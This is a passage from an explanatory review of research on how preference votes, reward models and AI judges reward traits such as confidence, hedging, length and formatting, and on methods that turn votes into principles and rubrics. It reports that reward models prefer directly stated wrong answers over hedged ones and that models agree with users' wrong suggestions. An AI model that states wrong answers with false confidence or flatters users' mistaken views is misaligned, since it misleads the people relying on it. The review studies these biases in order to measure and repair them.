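| makes more confident statements | 62% | 65% | 61% |
| is more concise | 40% | 28% | 36% |
| acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | 41% | 53% | 48% |
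| has a more avoidant tone | 17% | 49% | 41% |

Arena voters rejected evasive responses five times out of six. They were much milder towards responses that admitted more limits than their rivals, which won 41% of the time, and raters in the other two collections were close to neutral about such responses. The 41% may overstate the penalty for honesty, since some of these responses were probably evasive too. If every evasive response also admitted more limits than its rival, the remaining responses that admitted more limits would have won about 57% of the time. The published totals aren't enough to calculate the true figure between these two, but the public annotations are.

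The analysis depends heavily on whether the AI judge can recognise these traits. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs by hand for ten traits. Where they and Gemini both saw a difference, they agreed on its direction 88% of the time on average. But the ten traits did not include acknowledging uncertainty, and confidence was one of the harder traits to label. The two researchers agreed on which response was more confident only 67% of the time.

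AI judges can also differ in how they rate confidence. When Findeis and colleagues compared newer models with GPT-4o, Gemini gave GPT-5.1-Chat a strength of −0.12 for confident statements, meaning slightly less confident than GPT-4o, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it +0.44 on the same responses. A finding about confidence from a single AI judge therefore needs to be checked with another judge.

The toolkit doesn't hold length constant either, and the traits it measures tend to occur together. Responses that the judge rates as factually correct are also more structured, longer and more confident. This overlap may come partly from the responses themselves and partly from bias in the judge.

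### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

The same method can compare models by replacing the human choice with a label for the model that wrote each response. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Around the same time, Arena was testing an experimental version, and users noticed that the two behaved differently. The experimental version was no longer available, but Arena had published its responses. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version and compared the two sets of responses.

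The Arena version was more verbose in at least 97% of pairs. It also used more bold and italic text (strength 0.96), was more enthusiastic (0.95) and engaged more actively with the user (0.95). It was less formal (−0.37) and followed the requested output format slightly less well (−0.14). The two versions hardly differed in acknowledging uncertainty (−0.03).

The comparison can't establish why the two versions differ. Meta may have tuned the experimental version to win votes, and some of the differences fit that explanation. In the Arena votes from the summer of 2024 that Findeis and colleagues analysed, longer and better-formatted responses tended to win. But those votes barely favoured enthusiasm (0.03) or active engagement (0.01), where the two versions differ almost as much as they do in length.

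Developers can know what voters reward and still decide to build something else. With the same kind of votes available, other developers have moved in opposite directions. Compared with GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro uses far more bold and italic text (0.68) and GPT-5.3-Chat uses far less (−0.43).

### What models write and what people prefer

Models may learn to produce too much or too little of a trait that people reward. *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares human and model preferences trait by trait, which it calls factor-level preference alignment. For summarising, following instructions and answering questions about a document, it examines which traits people favour and whether the model favours the same ones as people, first when writing responses and then when judging them.

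The models matched people's priorities well when they judged responses but poorly when they wrote their own. A model might correctly pick the one-line tomato answer as the better of two, yet write four bullet points when a gardener asks it directly. Oh and colleagues used this gap to improve the models' writing, partly by using the models' own judgments to guide fine-tuning.

If an assistant writes too much, the raters may have rewarded length, or training may have made the model wordier than they preferred. Inferring what raters wanted therefore requires measuring their votes, not just observing the assistant's habits.

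### Why the weights are correlations

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give an example of a choice that fits several explanations. When a student picks Brown over Penn State, people attribute the choice to Brown's small classes rather than its earlier place in the alphabet, because they know something about students. The standard Bradley–Terry model includes no such knowledge, so it treats every difference between the two options as an equally plausible reason.

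Each regression in *What's in My Human Feedback?* includes only one feature and length, so the weight on that feature also reflects the effect of anything else that tends to accompany it, as headers accompanied bold text and lists in the French arena votes. The 21-point penalty for cautious framing on Arena could therefore partly reflect a dislike of refusals, because cautious responses are often partial refusals and voters disliked refusals even more. Movva and colleagues checked that the voters' taste for sexual content was not just a dislike of refusals, but they report no such check for caution.

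One of their own findings shows that a weight can mislead. Community Alignment raters appeared to dislike mentions of environmental sustainability, at −34 points, but they were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. In the examples, someone asks what to wear to a formal event and one response tells them to rent or buy second-hand for environmental reasons. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of these raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

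Movva and colleagues accept that they can't be sure any feature caused a choice, but argue that "features need not be causal in order for models to learn them." This is a good answer for a developer about to train on the data, because a reward model trained on these votes could learn to mark down sustainability everywhere, even in answers to people who ask about it. Similarly, a model trained on HH-RLHF could learn to avoid all expressions of uncertainty when the raters only wanted an answer. Findeis and colleagues defend their own correlations in much the same way.

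However, a correlation shows only what a model could learn from the votes, and the model might instead learn some other trait that fits them equally well. The relabelling experiment gives direct evidence only for refusals. The reply also doesn't show whether raters rejected doubtful answers because of the doubt or because of the missing advice.

Asking raters can help narrow down the reasons for their choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option and condensed them into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as how much an action protects privacy. After each choice, participants saw what the system had inferred about them and could correct it. In experiments on moral dilemmas and on films, each with about 450 people, the model predicted new choices better when restricted to these dimensions than when restricted to random ones, and participants' corrections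 could improve the predictions further.

They have not run this experiment on AI responses, which look like a harder case because the dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. A rater's correction is also still the rater's own account of the choice, which can be mistaken. Someone who rejected the bulleted tomato answer because it looked tedious may sincerely report rejecting it because the frost warning was unnecessary.

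## Turning comparisons into written principles and rubrics

A language model can generate possible reasons for thousands of votes, and researchers can test each reason on the other votes. The reasons that also explain those votes form a list of criteria in plain English, which a developer can read and dispute far more easily than the parameters of a reward model.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a developer writes principles and an AI judge uses them to choose between responses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process, starting from recorded choices and searching for a short constitution that lets an AI judge reproduce as many of them as possible.

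Suppose a rater picked Response A to the tomato question. In the first step, a language model receives both responses and the rater's choice, then proposes a few rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice, such as "Select the response that gives a definite answer". It does this twice for each pair, the second time with a prompt for rules about flaws, such as "Select the response that leaves out a warning", because a single prompt rarely produced rules about both merits and flaws.

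Many of the rules will be near-duplicates, so the second step groups them by meaning and the third keeps one rule at random from each group. In the fourth step, a model applies every remaining rule to every pair and answers "A", "B" or "not applicable". The last step discards rules that don't help reproduce the choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by correct answers minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few, usually five. When Findeis and colleagues picked rules at random instead of testing them, the judge's agreement with one set of choices fell from 66% to 41%.

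The method works well on choices that follow known rules. One test used 30 pairs made with three arbitrary preferences: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. An AI judge that looked for the better text matched 38% of the choices. It matched 87% when given a constitution derived from the same 30 pairs.

AlpacaEval, a collection of paired responses to instructions with human choices of the better one, is a harder test. The researchers derived constitutions from 65 of its pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o, as the judge, matched 72.6% of the human choices without a constitution and 68.5% with one. When the researchers reversed every choice, its agreement rose from 26.9% without a constitution to 66.4% with one. The principles therefore helped only when the choices went against the judge's own preferences. A judge's agreement with ordinary human choices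 is weak evidence for a constitution, because the judge might have agreed as often without it.

Findeis and colleagues also wrote constitutions for particular people. PRISM participants from one region ranked the model Mistral-7B unusually high, and a constitution based on 30 of their votes favoured concise responses. It matched 77% of those votes, compared with 58% for a judge with no constitution and 50% for one using another region's constitution, which tended to favour more detail. For one Arena user with 12 votes, a personal constitution typically raised the number of matches from 10 to 11. The researchers tested both constitutions on the votes they came from, so they are possible explanations of those votes and haven't been shown to predict new ones.

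### Two descriptions of the same answer

The researchers also hand-picked principles that might reveal a bias, several of them about directness or hedging, and tested them on larger sets of votes. In this table, accuracy is how often the response that better fits the principle won, counting only the pairs to which the principle applies.

| "Select the response that…" | Arena: accuracy | Arena: applies to | PRISM: accuracy | PRISM: applies to |
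|---|---|---|---|---|
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 57% | 11% | 49% | 31% |
| avoids acknowledging complexity of the issue | 38% | 10% | 37% | 26% |
| presents ambiguous or non-committal language | 30% | 1% | 47% | 13% |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 41% | 10% | 58% | 46% |

Both of the first two principles could describe Response A, which is definite and ignores every complication. Yet on Arena, choosing by the first principle gives the winning response more often than not, while choosing by the second usually gives the losing one. The model that applied the principles may have matched them to different responses because "definitive" sounds like a merit and "avoids acknowledging" sounds like a fault. The first row alone suggests that Arena voters like bluntness and the second that they dislike it, so a developer would have to read the pairs to find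 out which is right.

### Why a list of principles is not a decision rule

A constitution might contain the principles "prefer the direct answer" and "prefer the answer that states its doubt". Each might predict votes fairly well by itself. On the tomato question, the first favors A and the second favors B, and the constitution doesn't specify which principle takes priority. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue that a list of principles is not a decision rule until something specifies how to combine them. "Executor" is their term for whatever combines the principles.

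Their simplest executor takes a majority vote among the principles that apply. With two principles, the tomato vote is tied, and their software breaks ties in favour of whichever response comes first. Adding a third principle, "prefer the answer that is easy to scan", makes B win by two to one because it uses bullets. Another executor uses only the applicable principle that has best predicted past votes, so A wins if that principle is directness. The usual executor is an AI judge that reads the whole list and makes an overall judgement, which may depend on how serious it rates the risk of frost.

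Clifford and colleagues compared these executors on votes from PRISM, AlpacaEval and Arena, using six language models and constitutions of 30 principles. They also tried a decision tree, a flow chart of questions about which response each principle favours. The "original" columns use principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, and the "refined" columns use a revised method, ICAI+.

| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refined | Agreement with AI judge, original | Agreement with AI judge, refined |
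|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Most accurate principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original principles, the AI judge and the majority vote disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs. The judge was also more accurate, but it could draw on its own preferences wherever the principles were vague or didn't cover the case, so its accuracy can't be attributed to the principles alone.

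Conflict between principles probably explains only part of the disagreement. Many of the original principles were narrow, such as one favoring "more specific hashtags". In 14 of the 18 model-dataset combinations, the median principle applied to fewer than 7% of the training pairs. On some pairs, the majority vote may therefore have included only one or two principles, or none, while the AI judge had two full responses to read.

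The decision tree did worst, and Clifford and colleagues give a mathematical reason. With 29 principles that each favour A or B, a path through the tree can safely end in "A" only after finding 15 that favour A, which leaves at most 14 unchecked. Each such path therefore covers at most 2¹⁴ of the 2²⁸ combinations of verdicts in which A has a majority, so a tree that always matched the majority would need at least 2¹⁴ (16,384) end points for A alone. Any tree small enough to read has to rely on a few principles and ignore the others, so it can't add up many weak reasons.

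### Different readings of one principle

Before an executor can combine the principles, a model has to decide which response each principle favours. One model might accept the "may" and "could" in Response B as expressing uncertainty, while another might call them hedging and say that the principle doesn't apply.

Clifford and colleagues gave the same principles to all six models. When two models both considered a principle applicable, they picked the same response 72.2% of the time with the original principles and 73.0% with the refined ones. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0% for the original principles, but its detailed tables give 72.2%.) When a single model applied the same principles twice, its judgments matched only 80.5% of the time.

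The researchers conclude that a substantial part of the disagreement comes from real differences in how models interpret the text. However, inconsistency within individual models could account for most of it, since two models disagreed on about 28% of votes and a single model disagreed with itself on nearly 20%. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowers the average agreement. Pairs that included it agreed about 66% of the time on the original principles, compared with about 75% for other pairs. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed 79.9% of the time, almost as often as a model agreed with itself.

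### What refining the principles changed

ICAI+ tests each candidate principle on up to 100 training pairs. It drops principles that rarely apply and those that are right less than about 55% of the time. If a principle is right between 55% and 65% of the time, a model rewrites it using examples where the principle succeeded and failed. Many of the resulting principles include exceptions. For example, under one principle, the judge should select the response with concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

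Refinement raised agreement between the AI judge and the majority vote from 73.4% to 78.4%. The AI judge's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 65.5%, well within the margin of error of about two points. The majority vote's accuracy rose more, by 3.9 points, and nearly matched the judge's. This helps developers who want to audit decisions, because anyone can recount a vote among principles. After refinement, different models agreed about as often as before on which response a principle favours, and slightly less often on whether a principle applied at all.

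For the tomato question, a refined principle might be "prefer the direct answer, unless it leaves out a doubt that could change what the user does". This settles the conflict between being direct and expressing doubt, but like OpenAI's rule of thumb about uncertainty, it doesn't specify how likely frost has to be before the answer should mention it.

Constitutions with different principles can also predict votes about equally well, so good accuracy doesn't identify a single correct one. On PRISM, constitutions from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of the test votes. DeepSeek's had principles about understanding the user's concern and embodying a character's traits, while GPT-4o mini's had principles about inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice on cash flow. Someone who read only the first would get a different idea of what PRISM's raters wanted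 than someone who read only the second.

### CDRRM: criteria from the difference between two responses

A constitution has to apply to every prompt, so its principles tend to be either general or irrelevant to most questions. A rubric can list criteria for a single prompt. Developers have often had experts write rubrics, which is expensive, or had a language model write them, which tends to produce long, repetitive lists. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *CDRRM* that randomly deleting a few criteria from such rubrics and retraining the judge changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points.

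The researchers' own method starts from a pair with a recorded choice. A large model evaluates each response on the dimensions that matter for the prompt, such as logic or safety, and has to quote the text that supports each point. It then compares the two evaluations and writes a short rubric that explains why the chosen response won. A judge uses the rubric to compare the pair again, and the researchers keep the rubric only if the judge picks the same response as the recorded choice. They train a smaller model on the rubrics they keep, so that it can write rubrics for new pairs from the prompt and both responses.

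CDRRM can mark some of its criteria as "hard rules", but it assigns no numerical weights, and the judge decides how a violation affects the verdict. In one example, a user asks for an executive summary of a company. One response is a complete paragraph and the other is a long formatted report that breaks off mid-sentence. The small model Qwen3-8B preferred the report when it judged without a rubric. The judge chose the paragraph when it used CDRRM's rubric, which required a complete summary with no unrequested headers or bullets.

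With about 3,000 training examples for the rubric writer and an untrained Qwen3-8B as the judge, CDRRM averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 81.4% for the best ordinary reward model tested. The largest gain was on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is presented more attractively. CDRRM scored 81.1% there, and no ordinary reward model exceeded 54.3%. On RewardBench, however, the best ordinary reward model scored 95.1% and CDRRM scored 90.4%.

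CDRRM learned from the evaluations of a much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using rubrics instead of scores. A better test is the researchers' variant in which the large model wrote rubrics without first evaluating each response. That variant averaged 79.0%, so the comparison step accounts for much of the improvement.

### C2: rubrics that help and rubrics that mislead

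A model can judge responses less accurately when it writes its own rubrics. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested this in *C2* with two models of eight billion parameters each, one from the Tulu 3 family and one from Qwen3. They first trained each model to reason about a pair of responses and name the better one. Adding self-written rubrics lowered the Tulu model's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 55.0% to 52.8%, but raised the Qwen model's slightly, from 74.7% to 75.6%.

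Individual rubrics can help or hurt much more than the averages suggest. On 300 hard pairs, Qwen was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. For Tulu, the figures were 50.3%, 58.5% and 39.6%. However, GPT-5 had sorted the rubrics into good and bad partly by how well they distinguished the response already known to be preferred from the rejected one, which makes the gap look larger than it would be in practice.

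C2 puts this variation to use. For each pair, a model writes 16 rubrics, each a short explanation followed by yes-or-no questions. The researchers measure how each rubric changes the judge's margin:

m = log P(recorded choice) − log P(other response)

A rubric is helpful if it makes m positive and higher than without the rubric. It is misleading if it makes m negative and lower than without the rubric. Suppose the rater chose Response A, and the judge gives A a 40% chance of being better when it has no rubric, so m is −0.41. The rubric "Does the response say whether the plant will survive?" might raise the chance to 60% and m to +0.41, which is helpful. The rubric "Does the response cover the relevant conditions?" might lower the chance to 30% and m to −0.85, which is misleading. A rubric that raised the chance to 45% would be neither, because m would rise but the judge would still pick B.

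C2 then trains two models on the most helpful and most misleading rubrics for each pair. One learns to write helpful rubrics, and the other learns to judge pairs and to label each rubric as helpful or misleading. When the second model labels a new rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without that rubric. C2 uses or discards each rubric as a whole rather than weighting its individual questions.

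This raised average accuracy to 58.3% for Tulu and 78.5% for Qwen, three to four points above the reasoning judge for both models, using the same human choices. C2 uses about 2.5 times as much computation as the reasoning judge. It still led by roughly two to three points on RewardBench when the reasoning judge got a matching number of extra attempts and took a majority vote. The ability to reject rubrics contributed more than better rubric writing. When nine out of ten rubrics were good, though, the Tulu version did slightly worse than a judge that couldn't reject any, apparently because it threw away useful ones.

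### Support Vector Rubrics: learning the weights

In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) most directly address how to combine criteria. They ask a language model what distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one in tens of thousands of pairs from Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data, then merge the answers into a bank of about a thousand criteria. A small network selects the relevant criteria for each new prompt before any response is available, so the criteria can't be tailored to a favoured answer.

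For each criterion, an AI judge marks both responses as pass or fail and says which is better. A pass against a fail is worth 1 point and being better is worth 0.25, so the verdict z runs from −1.25 to +1.25. The final margin adds up the verdicts:

F = Σ (relevance to the prompt × learned weight × z)

A positive F means that the first response wins. Training minimises log(1 + exp(−F)), which equals −log σ(F), the same loss that trains an ordinary reward model. The method therefore closely resembles the regression that gives each trait a criterion weight, except that its traits are written criteria whose weights vary with the prompt.

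Here is an invented set of criteria for the tomato question, with relevance and learned weight multiplied into one number:

| Criterion | Better response | z | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says whether the plant will survive | A | +1.25 | 0.8 |
| Mentions a risk the user can act on tonight | B | −1.25 | 1.2 |
| Avoids unrequested formatting | A | +1.25 | 0.3 |

The margin is 1.25 × (0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3), or about −0.13, so B wins narrowly. If every weight were 1, the margin would be +1.25 and A would win easily.

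After each round of training, the researchers collect the pairs that the system gets wrong or only just gets right. A language model then writes a plausible but inferior alternative to each chosen response. Further criteria come from both the collected pairs and these new ones, and the researchers remove any that add little or repeat others. The method's name comes from support vector machines, a type of classifier whose decision boundary depends on the cases closest to it.

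The main test is RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs whose surface features often mislead judges. GPT-OSS-120B, acting as the judge, scored 82.8% with the learned criteria, close to the 83.1% it scored with rubrics people wrote for each question. It scored 55.2% with no rubric and 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself. Skywork, a leading ordinary reward model, scored 61.0%.

Most of the improvement depends on the weights. When Sun and colleagues weighted the same criteria equally, accuracy fell by 18.5 points to 64.3%, only 5.3 points higher than with the judge's own rubrics. This strongly supports Clifford and colleagues' argument, since the same criteria gave very different results when combined differently.

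The advantage over a plain reward model disappears on more typical material. Across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, Skywork averaged 90.3%, Support Vector Rubrics 87.2% and the same judge without rubrics 87.0%. Support Vector Rubrics did much better than Skywork at checking precise instructions (81.9% against 64.1%) but much worse on RewardBench 2's safety questions (72.4% against 96.7%).

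The system performed nearly as well as the human-written rubrics, but it may not have learned the same criteria. The two disagreed on 26.8% of RubricBench's pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. In one of these pairs, a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement. The learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions over the correct choice, a response that rewrote the statement. The human rubric explicitly required a revised text.

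### What a choice cannot reveal about a rubric

All these methods work backwards from a choice to the criteria behind it. The forward direction is easy. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a response's rubric score as the weighted share of criteria it meets:

R = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each z is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a rubric gives "says whether the plant will survive" a weight of 3 and "mentions frost" a weight of 2. Response A meets only the first and scores 0.6, and Response B meets only the second and scores 0.4, so anyone who applies the rubric consistently will choose A.

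Now suppose we know only the vote for A. Even given the criteria and weights, six patterns of met and missed criteria would produce it. For example, A might meet both criteria or only mention frost, while B meets neither. The number of patterns grows quickly with more criteria. In a benchmark by Xie and colleagues, each rubric has two essential criteria with a weight of 3 and four softer ones with a weight of 1. Two responses can meet or miss those criteria in 4,096 combinations, and the first response wins in 1,806 of them.

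Unlike a vote, a rubric score shows what to fix in the losing response, and it can show that both responses are poor. But the score is only as good as the rubric's criteria. A rubric that doesn't mention frost gives Response A full marks even if following its advice would leave the plant to die.

The same asymmetry limits what we can conclude from the learned rubrics. If the rater chose A, a rubric that requires a clear yes or no will reproduce the vote, and so will one that forbids bullet points. CDRRM could keep either rubric, and C2 could label either one as helpful. Support Vector Rubrics can do better if its data includes pairs that separate the two traits.

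Labelling each criterion directly avoids this guesswork but takes more effort. Xie and colleagues needed 24 labels for each question, covering six criteria for each of four responses, and used GPT-4o to produce them. A person who checked a sample of 100 responses agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and on the winner in 96.0% of pairs. Some disagreements about criteria did not change which response won, so recording only the winners would have hidden them.

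## Controlled tests of reward models and AI judges

A rater who voted for the one-line tomato answer may not know how they would have voted if it had begun with "I'm not sure". With a reward model, a developer can write that version and score it. The original and the edited answer form a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of a response that differ in one trait only:

> Your tomato plant will survive a night at 2 °C.

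> I'm not entirely sure, but I think your tomato plant will survive a night at 2 °C.

If the second version scores lower, the added words caused the drop, because nothing else changed. A regression on collected votes can't establish this, because it can adjust only for measured differences, and the responses may also differ in ways nobody measured.

The test shows only how the hedge affects the scorer's output, not why raters voted as they did or whether the hedge would help a gardener. A hedge might change a reward model's score in an answer about tomatoes but not in one about tax, so researchers average the results over hundreds or thousands of pairs.

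A change in score does not always change which response wins. If the tomato answer scores 2.0 and its rival scores 1.5, the tomato answer still wins if a hedge lowers its score by 0.2 points, but loses if the hedge lowers it by 0.7. *DynaCF* (2026) measures how much rewriting the formatting, length or tone of the chosen response changes its lead over the rejected response, and whether the lead turns negative.

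### When the rewrite changes something else

Researchers usually have a language model do the editing, and it often tidies the text as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *RATE*, using film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. When they told GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel, it also corrected the typos. The reward model gave one misspelt review a score of −7.6 and its rewrite, which began with a consonant, −5.6. Someone who overlooked the corrected typos would conclude that the reward model gives reviews lower scores for beginning with a vowel.

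The remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the clean version back so that it began with a vowel again, still without typos, and this version also scored −5.6. The effect of the trait is then the difference between the two rewrites:

effect = score(rewrite with the trait) − score(rewrite without it)

The correct estimate here is zero. As the researchers added more typos, the estimate averaged over many reviews stayed near zero, while the estimate from a single rewrite got steadily worse.

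The correction assumes that the editor's unwanted changes are about equally likely in both directions, and that they affect the score by the same amount whether or not the trait is present. Suppose a model removes the hedge from an answer about tomatoes and deletes the frost warning with it, then adds the hedge back along with a new reason for doubt. The two rewrites differ in more than the hedge, so the estimated effect of the hedge will include the effect of the added reason.

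When Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models of 2024, length affected scores much less than a plain comparison of long and short responses had suggested. They conclude that the well-known "length bias" may come mainly from the cruder measurement.

Hedging raises a further problem because a hedge is part of what a sentence claims. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) instructs a model to make a scientific sentence claim more than its evidence supports while keeping the facts, style and length the same. A good judge should score the two versions differently, so a change in score is not itself a fault, and a test of hedging has to specify which version should score higher.

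### Plain, emphatic and hedged answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, ran an early test of this kind on a reward model from the volunteer project Open Assistant. They gave the model questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of a reply. Plain openings, such as "It's", scored 4.03 on average. Emphatic ones, such as "I'm 100% certain it's", scored 0.82, and hedged ones, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", scored −1.86. If these are Bradley–Terry scores, a plain opening would beat an emphatic one 96% of the time and a hedged one more than 99% of the time.

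The researchers then looked for the same pattern in the data used to train the reward model. Emphatic wording was slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), although they had expected raters to favour it. The gap was larger for hedged wording (5.02% in rejected responses and 4.47% in chosen ones). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged responses 8% less often than emphatic ones and 9% less often than plain ones. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a bias against weakening phrases, not a preference for certainty. The responses also differed in content, so the rater figures are correlations, unlike the reward scores.

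A reward model that favours plain statements can mislead readers, because it pushes an assistant towards wording that people read as confident, even when the assistant doesn't know the answer. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw only the opening of an answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones, and looked up about 90% of the hedged answers.

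AI judges of the same period had a similar bias against hedged answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added emphatic or hedging phrases to answers to factual questions and asked each judge to grade them against a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in plain wording, 91.2% in emphatic wording and 73.7% in hedged wording. Hedging lowered the acceptance rate of the much smaller Llama-3-8B from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo was an exception, accepting slightly more of the answers when they were hedged.

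Nine people did the same task on 100 answers, and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. This doesn't contradict the rater data, because these people were given the correct answer and judged only whether the response matched it. They had no reason to use hedging as a clue to whether the response was right. The AI judges were also given the correct answer, but most of them still marked hedged answers down.

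### Four answers in the right order

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, specify how a reward model should rank right and wrong answers with and without a hedge. If the model has some ability at the task, its scores should follow this order:

right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

This matches the ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec.

The researchers tested five reward models on four sets of questions covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Three came from the Skywork family, including the model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, and one came from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was the Open Assistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. Direct answers began "The answer is…", and hedged ones began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". A fixed template avoids unintended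 changes that a language model might introduce.

In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. The exception was the Allen Institute's model on one set, where the hedged version won 63% of the time. Hedging the right answer lowered the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The old Open Assistant model lost the least, 9.4 points, but it was close to guessing even without the hedge. The four newer models lost between 22.6 and 30.6 points.

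The table shows win rates averaged over the four question sets, before and after the repair described below. The last column covers only questions whose answers the model ranks correctly when none of them contains a hedge.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong | Hedged right beats direct wrong | Direct right beats hedged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 34% → 46% | 40% → 49% | 70% → 59% |
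| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 5% → 60% | 28% → 60% | 99% → 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 13% → 64% | 53% → 74% | 97% → 68% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 26% → 70% | 52% → 75% | 95% → 72% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 5% → 60% | 46% → 72% | 98% → 65% |

Before the repair, the leaderboard's top model, shown in the last row, rated a plainly stated wrong answer higher than a hedged correct one more than half the time.

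The test is narrow because every hedged answer uses the same phrase. The phrase also adds seven words and delays the answer, so a reward model that favors directness would score hedged answers lower for that too. Even so, directness is a poor reason to prefer a wrong answer.

### Removing the direction for hedging

The repair works on the list of numbers that a reward model computes from a response just before turning it into a score. Fein and colleagues collect these lists for many hedged answers and for the same answers without hedges, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents hedging. They then remove that direction from the list h for any new response:

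h′ = h − (p · h)p

If h were just (3, 4) and the hedging direction lay along the first coordinate, h′ would be (0, 4). The model computes its score from h′, so it doesn't need retraining.

The repair nearly eliminates the average penalty for hedging a right answer. The four newer models now usually rank a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one, as required. But they get worse at ranking right answers. Before the repair, they almost always put a direct right answer above a hedged right one. Afterwards, they get this wrong in roughly a third of cases, even on questions they can answer.

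After the repair, the remaining preference for direct answers depends on whether the model can identify the right answer. When a model ranks the answers to a question incorrectly without hedges, it chooses the direct version of the right answer over the hedged version only 33–48% of the time, compared with 59–72% when it ranks them correctly. Before the repair, most of the models preferred the direct version almost regardless of whether they could identify the right answer.

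The repair also has some effect beyond the template. On RewardBench 2, accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points for the four newer models. In the 257 cases where the repair changed which response a model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred response as expressing more uncertainty, with an average of 3.29 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.40 for the other response.

Removing a direction can destroy useful information. In a related test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the label each reward model preferred and whether the model ranked the answers correctly. Removing the direction completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, whose label preference had apparently been informative. Removing half of the direction left the second model's correlation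 unchanged.

Length, by contrast, affected the old and new models in opposite ways. On mathematics questions, the old Open Assistant model picked the correct solution over an incorrect one 49.5% of the time when the correct one was concise and 83.7% when it was padded to nearly three times the length. The newer models did worse when the correct solution was padded. The Allen Institute's model fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. Its developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. The repair brought that figure back up to 75.5%.

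The method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Even on questions they could answer, the models preferred to agree with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. On one question set, the method barely reduced the Allen Institute model's agreement with wrong suggestions, from 55.4% to 52.4%. It also cut the model's acceptance of correct suggestions, on questions the model had got wrong, from 78.0% to 19.6%. The models apparently represent agreement with correct and incorrect suggestions in much the same way.

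### Five traits compared with people's choices

Hedging can be judged by whether the answer is right or wrong, but there is no such clear standard for how much jargon an answer should contain. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares scorers with people instead. For each of five traits, the researchers used the double-rewrite method to make counterfactual pairs of answers to 100 questions. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The scorers were four reward models, all trained on the same public data, and three AI judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

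The paper measures how often a scorer prefers the version with more of the trait and how often its choice differs from most people's choice on the same pair. It calls the second measure miscalibration, although it doesn't involve stated confidence. On average, the reward models' choices differed from people's in 39.4% of pairs.

Reward models and people differed most on jargon and vagueness, at over 50% each. The models often preferred "hemodynamic homeostasis" to "healthy blood pressure", and several broad claims to one specific claim. They differed least on structure, at about 13%, because people liked lists about as often as the models did. *Judging the Judges* found that formatting can still sway AI judges. Their strongest bias was toward a particular style, usually Markdown over plain prose. This bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while the effect of response order never exceeded 0.04.

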